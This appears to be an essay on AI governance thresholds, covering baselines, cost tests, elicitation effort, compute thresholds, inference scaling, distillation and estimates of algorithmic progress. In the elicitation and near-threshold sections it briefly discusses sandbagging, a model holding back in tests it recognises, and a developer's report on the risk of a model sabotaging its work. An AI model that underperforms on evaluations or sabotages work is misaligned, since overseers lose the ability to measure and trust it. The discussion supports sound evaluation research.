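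|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2–8 hour software tasks (2025) | A human expert | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023 | Team with, for example, millions of dollars |
| OpenAI, known weapons made by novices | Tools of 2021 | None |
| OpenAI, High for research | Its researchers in 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical for research | Pace of progress in 2024, for the speed test | None |
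| Anthropic, replacing research staff | Its current staff | Within a factor of five of the staff's cost |

### A fixed year for human ability

Without a fixed baseline, evaluators can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over several models. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of making a weapon with the AI models of 2023, and each of the next three models doubles that chance, to 10%, 20% and 40%. Evaluators who compare each model with the one before will find a twofold increase every time, even though the last model raises the chance eightfold from its 2023 level.

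The baseline year determines which gains count. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so all the help that chatbots have given since counts. With Anthropic's 2023 baseline, only help beyond what that year's models offered counts. Either baseline can work, but a result measured against one doesn't apply to the other.

A rule that uses a task-length threshold should also specify which tools the people being timed may use, or keep the original timings. Otherwise, if programmers with AI assistants finish a former eight-hour task in two hours and evaluators update their timings, a model that can do the task will seem to have lost six hours of its horizon, though its abilities haven't changed.

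A fixed baseline year is easier to define than to reproduce in an experiment. In 2026, evaluators can ban recent AI tools from the control group, but they can't remove what its members have already learned from them. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that its comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice and said the comparison was meant to clarify the threshold. Where controlled trials from 2023 exist, researchers could reuse their results.

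Another drawback of old baselines is that once many freely available models exceed the 2023 level, a new model can cross the threshold without giving anyone a new ability. To deal with this, Anthropic assesses the absolute danger in its risk reports, and it must also compare its models with other developers' if it relies on the argument that those models pose the same danger anyway. That seems better than moving the baseline forward, which would hide the accumulated danger.

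Some baselines describe the target instead of the user. OpenAI's cyber thresholds refer to "hardened" systems, which can become harder to breach as defenders use AI to find and fix flaws. A model that breaks into most well-defended systems of 2025 might fail against those of 2028. Drafters can test a model against a preserved set of older systems to measure its ability, or against current systems to measure the current danger.

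### The price of running a model

A cost test separates a laboratory demonstration from a system that people can afford to use. A system that could do a researcher's job for a thousand times the researcher's salary would hardly change the pace of research. But under a cost test, a model can cross the threshold without becoming more capable, because it can become cheaper to run.

Suppose that a company's research staff cost $1 billion a year and that a model could do all their work for $20 billion. The model would not meet Anthropic's threshold, which in this case is $5 billion, or five times the staff cost, until its running cost fell fourfold. If running costs fell 3.9-fold a year, as training costs do at the rates used earlier, that would take about a year. It would take two years if they fell twofold a year, and about seven months if they fell tenfold a year.

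The crossing could also reverse. A 15% rise in chip rents, like the rise in Amazon's price for reserved H200 chips in January 2026, would raise a ratio of 4.8 to 5.5. If competitors bid up researchers' pay, the ratio would fall even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't specify whether to use its own cost of running the model or the price it charges customers, which includes a profit margin. It also doesn't fix the size of the staff, so the amount of work to replace changes whenever the company hires.

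A drafter could remove some of this movement by stating a budget and a price year. For example, a model might meet the threshold if it could replace the research staff of January 2026 for no more than five times what they cost then, with computation priced at that month's rental rates. Cheaper chips could then no longer push a model over the threshold, but better algorithms still could, because they reduce the operations needed for the same work. To exclude the effect of better algorithms too, the drafter would have to hold the model and the way it runs fixed, or test ability separately from cost.

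A threshold on research speed should probably use current prices, since a company will automate its research when it can afford to, whatever made it affordable. The same applies to misuse, because a weapons team that can suddenly afford an old model is a new danger. The drawback is that a fall in prices could push a model across the threshold unexpectedly. If a company regularly published its estimated ratio, outsiders could see it fall from, say, 20 to 10 to 6 and prepare for the crossing.

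A budget also limits how much computation a model may use on each task. Many models do better when they can reason for longer, so a test with a small budget can miss an ability that a user with more money would find.

### How hard the testers try

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. A weak result can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't draw it out. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the models was low.

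Anthropic's original policy called for using 1% of compute for elicitation. The company dropped this rule in October 2024, saying that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It instead asked testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. If the 1% referred to training compute, the allowance would have been 10^23 operations for a model trained with 10^25 operations, and 10^25 for one trained with 10^27. An attacker's budget does not grow with the size of the model, so the newer approach reflects the actual danger more closely.

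The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required testers to assume that someone might steal the model or get around its restrictions, so they worked with versions that lacked safety training. They also had to consider the gains from expert prompting, fine-tuning and better software around the model, and leave some headroom for methods that a moderately resourced group might use in the months after the test.

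A model may also hold back in a test. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for test answers that differ significantly from the model's performance in real conditions. If this happens, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. Extra prompting helps little if the model can recognise the test.

A threshold could specify the resources testers get to elicit a capability as precisely as it specifies the danger. For Anthropic's weapons threshold, the natural choice is to give testers what the imagined team has: a few million dollars, recent PhDs, access to the model without its restrictions, and a fixed number of months. A negative result would then show that this much effort had failed. If someone later published a better technique, the result might no longer hold, and testers would have to repeat the work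 with the same budget and the new technique.

### Results near the threshold

A precisely worded threshold can still be hard to apply. In a post introducing the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

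The main example was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before the studies finish.

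Judging automated research was similarly difficult. Earlier that month, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, which was its threshold at the time. It said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, even though the policy did not require one. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold. The current test is whether a model could do the work of the whole research staff. That is further from what models could do then, so it is easier to rule out for a while, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to test whether a model can do a job.

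One solution is to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This works well when the consequence is extra security, since a false alarm leads to expense and delay. A court would find it harder to justify fining a company just because nobody could prove its model was harmless. Even outside the law, Anthropic found that it could adopt safeguards while in doubt, but that doubt was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

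Subjective tests also give more power to whoever applies them. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that, according to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model for biological risks, cyber risks and sandbagging, but none assessed self-improvement. OpenAI has since said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. That may well be true, but without outside evaluators, readers have to rely on the company's word.

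Anthropic promises a public outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. However, Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that the model hasn't, the review doesn't start automatically. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still request one under a power it gained in April 2026.

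## The case that training compute is a poor guide to capability

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so most AI laws start by counting the operations used to train it. A threshold on that count is useful only if most dangerous models fall above it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that there is no good reason to expect this. She calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

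### Hooker's argument

Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, agrees that training a bigger model has been the most reliable way for a company to get a better one. She also agrees that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but those problems appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. For the newer dangers that concern lawmakers, she says, no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26.

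Hooker's central argument is that the performance gained from each training operation isn't stable. Cleaner data, training on instructions, access to tools and longer inputs all improve a model while adding few or no training operations. A new architecture can change the gain per operation completely, as the Transformer did for language. Fixed thresholds suit quantities that barely change from year to year, such as birth weight, which doctors use to decide which infants need extra care. Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and performance is extremely unstable by comparison.

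She gives examples of small models beating large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scores well below Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best average score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. The number of larger models scoring below the best small one also grew.

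These comparisons count parameters, not operations, and small models often train on much more text. Falcon 180B trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. The usual formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Llama did better with about 1/22 of the parameters but about a fifth of the compute. It also came out seven months later, which explains roughly a factor of two in the compute difference even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress used earlier. Hooker's point still holds in a weaker form, but Falcon is below the EU's threshold, so this example doesn't show a model under the threshold overtaking one above it. Cohere, which made Aya, has a commercial interest in the comparison, and it repeated Hooker's main recommendations to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

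Hooker's doubts about predicting abilities from compute are harder to answer. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but specific abilities often improve much more erratically, though code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers also frequently fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. Lawmakers who set a threshold for several years ahead are relying on long extrapolation, the kind of prediction that researchers do worst.

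President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10^26 for other models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM used six times the lower threshold, but in Hooker's view it did not pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

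Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for dangers the government has identified. They could rank general-purpose and specialised models separately. Her precedents include the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with wages. She also wants governments to agree on how to count operations.

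A percentile threshold would give new regulators a steady supply of models to learn from. But it compares models only with one another. If every model released in a year were harmless, the regulator would still examine the top tenth, and if half were dangerous, it would miss most of them. Developers would also struggle to predict a model's rank before training it, because the rank depends on what everyone else releases.

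### A filter that need not measure risk

Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker by name, agreeing that compute is a crude proxy for risk. But they say her essay lacks nuance about the thresholds' purpose, which is to trigger light, reversible duties. Rules on discrimination, privacy and copyright shouldn't depend on compute at all.

On this view, Llama-3 8B beating Falcon 180B doesn't matter, because a compute filter fails when a dangerous model falls below its threshold, and Heim and Koessler expect that to be rare. Methods that improve small models usually improve large ones too, sometimes by more, so a small model is unlikely to jump ahead by several generations of scaling. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, similarly argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers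 should appear in those models first.

Heim and Koessler's claim that the compute count is hard to evade assumes that developers keep the same training method. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives developers another reason to change methods. The extra incentive is probably small, since startups, universities and Chinese companies short of chips already have strong reasons to use less compute.

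The reply to Hooker is sound as long as capability can't rise much without a larger training run. Without one, it can rise mainly through post-training, more computation when the model is used, and learning from a stronger model.

### Post-training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more training compute would match such improvements, using the compute-equivalent gain described earlier. They searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a model with some technique beat a larger model without it. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a minimum estimate of the gain.

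Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times the compute to train. On those tests, the gain from tool use was therefore equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. On another set of questions, the largest model Toolformer beat had taken about seven times the compute, so Davidson and colleagues can claim only a more than sevenfold gain.

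| Technique | Gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Learning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
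| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on human preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews techniques for improving models after their initial training. Most of them improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. The paper is one source of the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler quote.

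The figures overstate how broadly these techniques help. A calculator helps a model only with sums, while a larger training run improves it at almost everything. A figure can also depend heavily on the test, as the InstructGPT row shows. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and they don't know how the gains change in larger models or how much several techniques achieve together. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a gain of about ten for reasoning models on tests of science and mathematics.

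No threshold based on training operations captures the gains from low-compute techniques like these, even if it counts fine-tuning as well as pre-training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 1% for fine-tuning. The total is 9.1 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold, but the model may perform on the relevant tests like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26. Other people can also add tools and prompts after release, when the developer has finished counting.

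Reinforcement learning is different because it now uses a lot of compute. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it took about a fifth as much as pre-training. Starting from that ratio, it would overtake pre-training within two and a half to five months at the growth rates quoted earlier. Growth that fast has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's training compute, and nobody outside the companies knows how much it uses now. According to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, too few figures on post-training compute are public to work out a reliable trend.

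Even so, reinforcement learning escapes only thresholds that count pre-training alone, as Heim and Koessler recommended. The EU and California both include it.

### Computation at the time of use

A user can also get better results from a trained model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, and roughly estimates how much of one can replace the other.

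| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | About 10-fold |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100-fold |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

They had seen the last rate only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt automatically. Combining techniques helps less than one might hope, because two methods that work in the same way interfere with each other. They expect combinations to reduce training compute by at most a factor of 100 to 1,000.

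Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turns the exchange rate into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

Ord considers a model trained with 10^24 operations that gets 10,000 times its usual inference compute. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 operations, which he rounds to 10^27. A model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold would then perform like one well above the American threshold of 10^26.

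Ord admits that most techniques for using more inference compute eventually stop helping, and that a model like GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. He expects that limit to rise quickly, because OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without its performance levelling off. But o3 was also better trained, so inference explains only part of the difference.

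Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's worry on benchmark results from many models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with around 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with around 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The difference in operations is probably smaller still, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token.

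A ratio of 1.4 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.71 in Ord's formula, and 1.2 to about 0.86. The new measurement therefore supports his exchange rate, if anything on the generous side. The disagreement is about how much training compute inference can replace. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as inference compute rose, in every half-year of releases, and that models with more training compute did better at any given inference budget. Both findings count against the claim that extra inference can raise a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^27.

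The evidence for a ceiling on the gains from extra tokens is still fairly weak. Most of the curves join the best scores of different models, so a curve can flatten because the models that use the most tokens are worse, even if extra tokens still help. On most of the tests, the token budget at which scores peaked also grew over time. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, which proposes a treaty based on training thresholds, although the post doesn't represent the institute's views.

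Both narrow and broad counts of training compute leave out extra inference, because it happens after training ends. The computation it requires does limit the problem. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times the computation, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so a model improved this way can't immediately do the work of millions of people.

Someone who needs only one good answer faces no such limit. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the number of operations a language model needs to generate one token is roughly the square root of the number used to train it. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^15 operations. Using 10,000 times as many would bring the total to about 10^19, a hundred-thousandth of the training compute.

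### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, the example given earlier, predates modern chatbots, but Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later language model that its developers fine-tuned on a larger model's detailed explanations. The fine-tuning added about 2.5% to the training compute and improved results on a range of tests about as much as using 10 times the training compute would have. At that rate, a student trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would have used 5.1 × 10^24 after fine-tuning and would perform on those tests like a model trained with 5 × 10^25.

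The EU's count of a model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Fenwick doubts that a company could rely on this gap, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators.

A developer can also use a model to generate its own training data. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. A base model suggested promising moves, and a search procedure called the model thousands of times to look further ahead, which made it a much stronger player. DeepMind had this stronger version play 25,000 games against itself, trained the base model to predict the moves that the search had favoured, then repeated the process with the improved model. Ord thinks a similar loop could make language models' abilities grow explosively,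 if it works outside domains with clear right answers.

The loop needs a lot of inference during development, and inference is getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one standard set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year. This figure is very uncertain. A weighted average gives 32,000, or 27 without one group of results that the expensive first reasoning model distorted. Public data don't show whether any company is running such a loop.

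A threshold on pre-training compute alone would miss most of the computation used to generate training data, which the EU's broader count includes. Distillation therefore avoids a broad count only to the extent that the count excludes the teacher model's computation.

### Whether the largest runs still produce the best models

At least once in 2025, the largest training run did not produce the best model. OpenAI used less pre-training for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the stronger reasoning model. Transformer attributes the reduction in pre-training to a shortage of computing resources. Companies couldn't scale up pre-training while also running their models and doing the experiments needed to improve them, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer. On that account, larger runs still worked, but OpenAI had a better use for its chips that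 year.

A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter notes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. The writer thinks better data probably explains this better than algorithms whose benefits grow with scale. In Ruiloba Portilla's August 2026 comparison, however, the models with more training compute were still ahead at any given inference budget. These findings are compatible because compute can still help even though it no longer determines how the top models rank.

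Hooker has since renewed her argument in an essay, *On the slow death of scaling*. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, notes that the essay appeared while the largest data-centre companies were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware. Their spending shows that they expect to need the chips, but they may plan to use them for something other than pre-training.

When training compute is used as a filter, whether GPT-5 fell below a legal threshold matters more than whether it used less compute than GPT-4.5. Capable models are more likely to fall below the American threshold than the European one, because the American threshold is ten times higher. By early 2025, Ord suspected that OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, had used fewer than 10^26 operations but outperformed what that much pre-training would give.

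### Possible repairs

The easiest fix is to count all the compute used in development, as the EU largely does. This would include reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the two parts of development that have grown most. It would still miss capability gains from a tool that takes 0.1% as much compute as the training run, or from a user paying for longer reasoning.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would, in theory, close the distillation gap. A student trained with 3 × 10^24 operations and a teacher trained with 10^26 would together count as 1.03 × 10^26. But a tiny chatbot that learned its conversational style from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model. A developer who buys the teacher's outputs from another company may also not know how much compute the teacher used. The rule makes most sense when the same company trains both models,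 because that company has both figures and could otherwise use a small student to avoid its duties. For other students, a capability test would be more accurate.

Some proposals set a separate limit for post-training. MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training runs above 10^23. A developer who uses a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, would cross the post-training limit with any base model above 5 × 10^23. Ord instead suggests covering every model above 10^26, plus any model above about 10^24 whose post-training teaches it to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. It also covers a large share of new models, because so many of them now reason.

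Ord advises against simply adding inference compute to the training compute count. A training threshold identifies a dangerous model, but if the threshold included inference, whether a model crossed it would depend on what each user did with the model. The same model could go from exempt to covered within a day.

Regulators could instead leave a safety margin. Heim and Koessler's suggestion of about a factor of ten would cover many of the gains that Davidson and colleagues found, but not the largest. It would also fall far short of the factor of about 630 that inference adds in Ord's example. A margin of 630 would lower the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^22. That is below the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model, so the threshold would exclude almost no general-purpose models.

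Testing a model at a stated inference budget covers all three routes, because it measures the model's ability however the model got it. Testers would need to use the best available tools and prompts, then report results at several budgets, such as 1, 100 and 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. The budget also has to be adjusted as prices change. If costs fall by a factor of 27 to 73 a year, a result that takes $1,000 of computation today will take $14 to $37 a year from now. The main drawback of testing is delay, since the results come too late to protect a model's weights during training. It works best as a second stage, after a broad operation count.

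Every fix that relies on counting compute also relies on developers reporting it honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check whether a developer avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning, or splitting a training run across several providers.

### The missing data

Companies already hold most of the data needed to settle the dispute. For each model, a regulator would need the number of operations spent on pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the name of any model it was distilled from, and its scores on tests of dangerous abilities at several inference budgets. The regulator could then work out what share of models below the threshold pass an important test at a budget an attacker could afford. If almost none do, Heim and Koessler are right that a crude filter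 is good enough. If the share grows every year, Hooker is right, and counting more kinds of compute or adding a modest margin won't help for long.

An experiment could test whether training compute limits the scores a model can reach with more inference compute. Researchers would train models by one method with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, give each the same kind of post-training, and increase the inference budget until the scores stopped rising. If models trained with more compute level off at higher scores, a training threshold still limits what anyone can get out of a model. If the models trained with less compute eventually catch up, the threshold only increases the inference compute needed for the same ability.

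The closest thing so far is Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on the tau2-bench test. The models offer only three levels of reasoning effort, which is too few to show where either stops improving.

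## How fast algorithms improve, and whether one number can express it

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Anyone who lowers a compute threshold on a schedule, or converts a training run into effective compute, needs a rate like this. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho collects the published estimates, whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

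Researchers have two ways to measure how fast algorithms improve. Some track which model reaches a fixed score with the least computation, while others fit a formula to many models' scores, computation and release dates.

### The cheapest model at a fixed score

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the least training computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less than AlexNet had used, which means that the requirement halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. Part of the gain came from AlexNet being trained for longer than necessary, and it would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data.

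The result also depends on the chosen score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives halving times for five levels of accuracy, and the last column shows them as yearly rates.

| Accuracy | Halving time in months | Yearly fall in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | About 250,000-fold |

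The last figure can't describe a lasting trend. Few models had reached 88%, and a line through a handful of models released close together can have almost any slope. Ho gives a similar example for language models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

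Ho's review includes Scher's December 2025 estimate of how fast the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen, based on language models released since 2023. Scher took an index that averages ten benchmarks and, for each level of the index, drew a line through the models that reached it with record-low computation. The lines showed the computation needed falling by a factor of about 2 to 30,000 per year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60. Scher's overall guess is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

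### Scores, computation and dates in one formula

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and others fitted a formula to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, writes it as

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β.

L is the loss, E its floor, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. q_N and q_D measure how productively a model uses its parameters and data, and the formula assumes that both grow exponentially with time. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. In the fitted formula, the computation needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. After a later update to the data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly reduction ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

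Loss is a poor basis for comparing today's models, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

1. Put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its score follows an S-shaped curve on either side.
2. Take families of models that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data, and measure how capability C rises with computation F. The formula is C = k × ln(F) + b, where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.
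3. Apply the average k to the most capable models of each period, which leaves the yearly rise in b.
4. Convert that rise into computation, using e^(rise in b / k).

Dividing the yearly rise in b (0.297) by the average k (0.168) gives 1.77, so the computation needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families, each with four models.

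| Family | k | Yearly fall in computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that extra computation does little for capability, so better algorithms must account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the low value for Llama 3.1 and trust it less than the others. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold. A separate check, using the model that needed the least computation to reach each level of capability, gave a median of tenfold and a range from twofold to 400-fold.

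### What the spread does to a threshold

The table shows how quickly a developer could match a model at the American threshold of 10^26 operations with a smaller training run.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Operations needed after two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Anson Ho's 2026 range | 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
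| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| Anson Ho's 2026 best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, training a matching model after two years would still take just over the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If they improve 60-fold a year, it would take less than the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. If a regulator lowered the threshold threefold a year but the true rate was tenfold, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years, which exceeds the tenfold safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggest.

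### Repeating an old capability or reaching a new one

Scher's figures describe catching up, which means repeating a capability with less computation after someone else has reached it. Progress at the frontier means using better algorithms to improve the most capable models that a given amount of computation can produce. The two rates can differ a lot because followers know the goal is achievable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

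Distillation shows the difference most clearly. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but it doesn't give a developer with 10^25 operations a capability that existing models lack. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models they identified as distilled, although developers often don't disclose distillation.

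A regulator who wants a threshold to keep covering one dangerous capability needs the catch-up rate, including distillation, because a distilled model can do the same harm. Predicting when AI will first automate research requires the frontier rate. Multiplying Scher's figure of 60-fold a year by fourfold annual growth in training compute would give 240-fold annual growth in effective compute. That would greatly overstate how fast the frontier advances if much of the 60-fold gain comes from copying.

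Catch-up figures may also be too high even for the regulator's purpose, because developers sometimes tune new models to popular benchmarks, and reasoning models rely partly on computation that happens after training and that the user pays for.

Some individual cases suggest slower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay by Byrnes, considers nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100, which includes engineering that made better use of the chips, comes to about 1.9-fold a year. Ho's review compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which took a similar amount of training compute but did much better on a test of general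 knowledge, and estimates a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. Both cases start from old and fairly weak models, so they may be weak evidence of how quickly today's best capabilities get cheaper.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho finds the guess of tenfold improvement a year hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a nearly millionfold gain. One possible explanation is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones.

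Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models of three designs: an LSTM, a Transformer with older components and a Transformer with modern ones. They trained all three on the same text and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The models ranged from 1.6 million parameters to 20 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformers. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of computation, C.

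| Design | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Older Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The exponents determine whether a single multiplier can exist. Suppose the old method has a loss of A₁ × C^(−a) above the floor and the new method has A₂ × C^(−b). Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

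If the exponents a and b are equal, the gain does not depend on computation, C, and one number describes it at every scale. For the LSTM and the older Transformer, a/b is about 0.75, so the gain grows roughly as C^0.25, or about 1.8-fold for each tenfold rise in computation. The exponents of the two Transformers are so close that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant.

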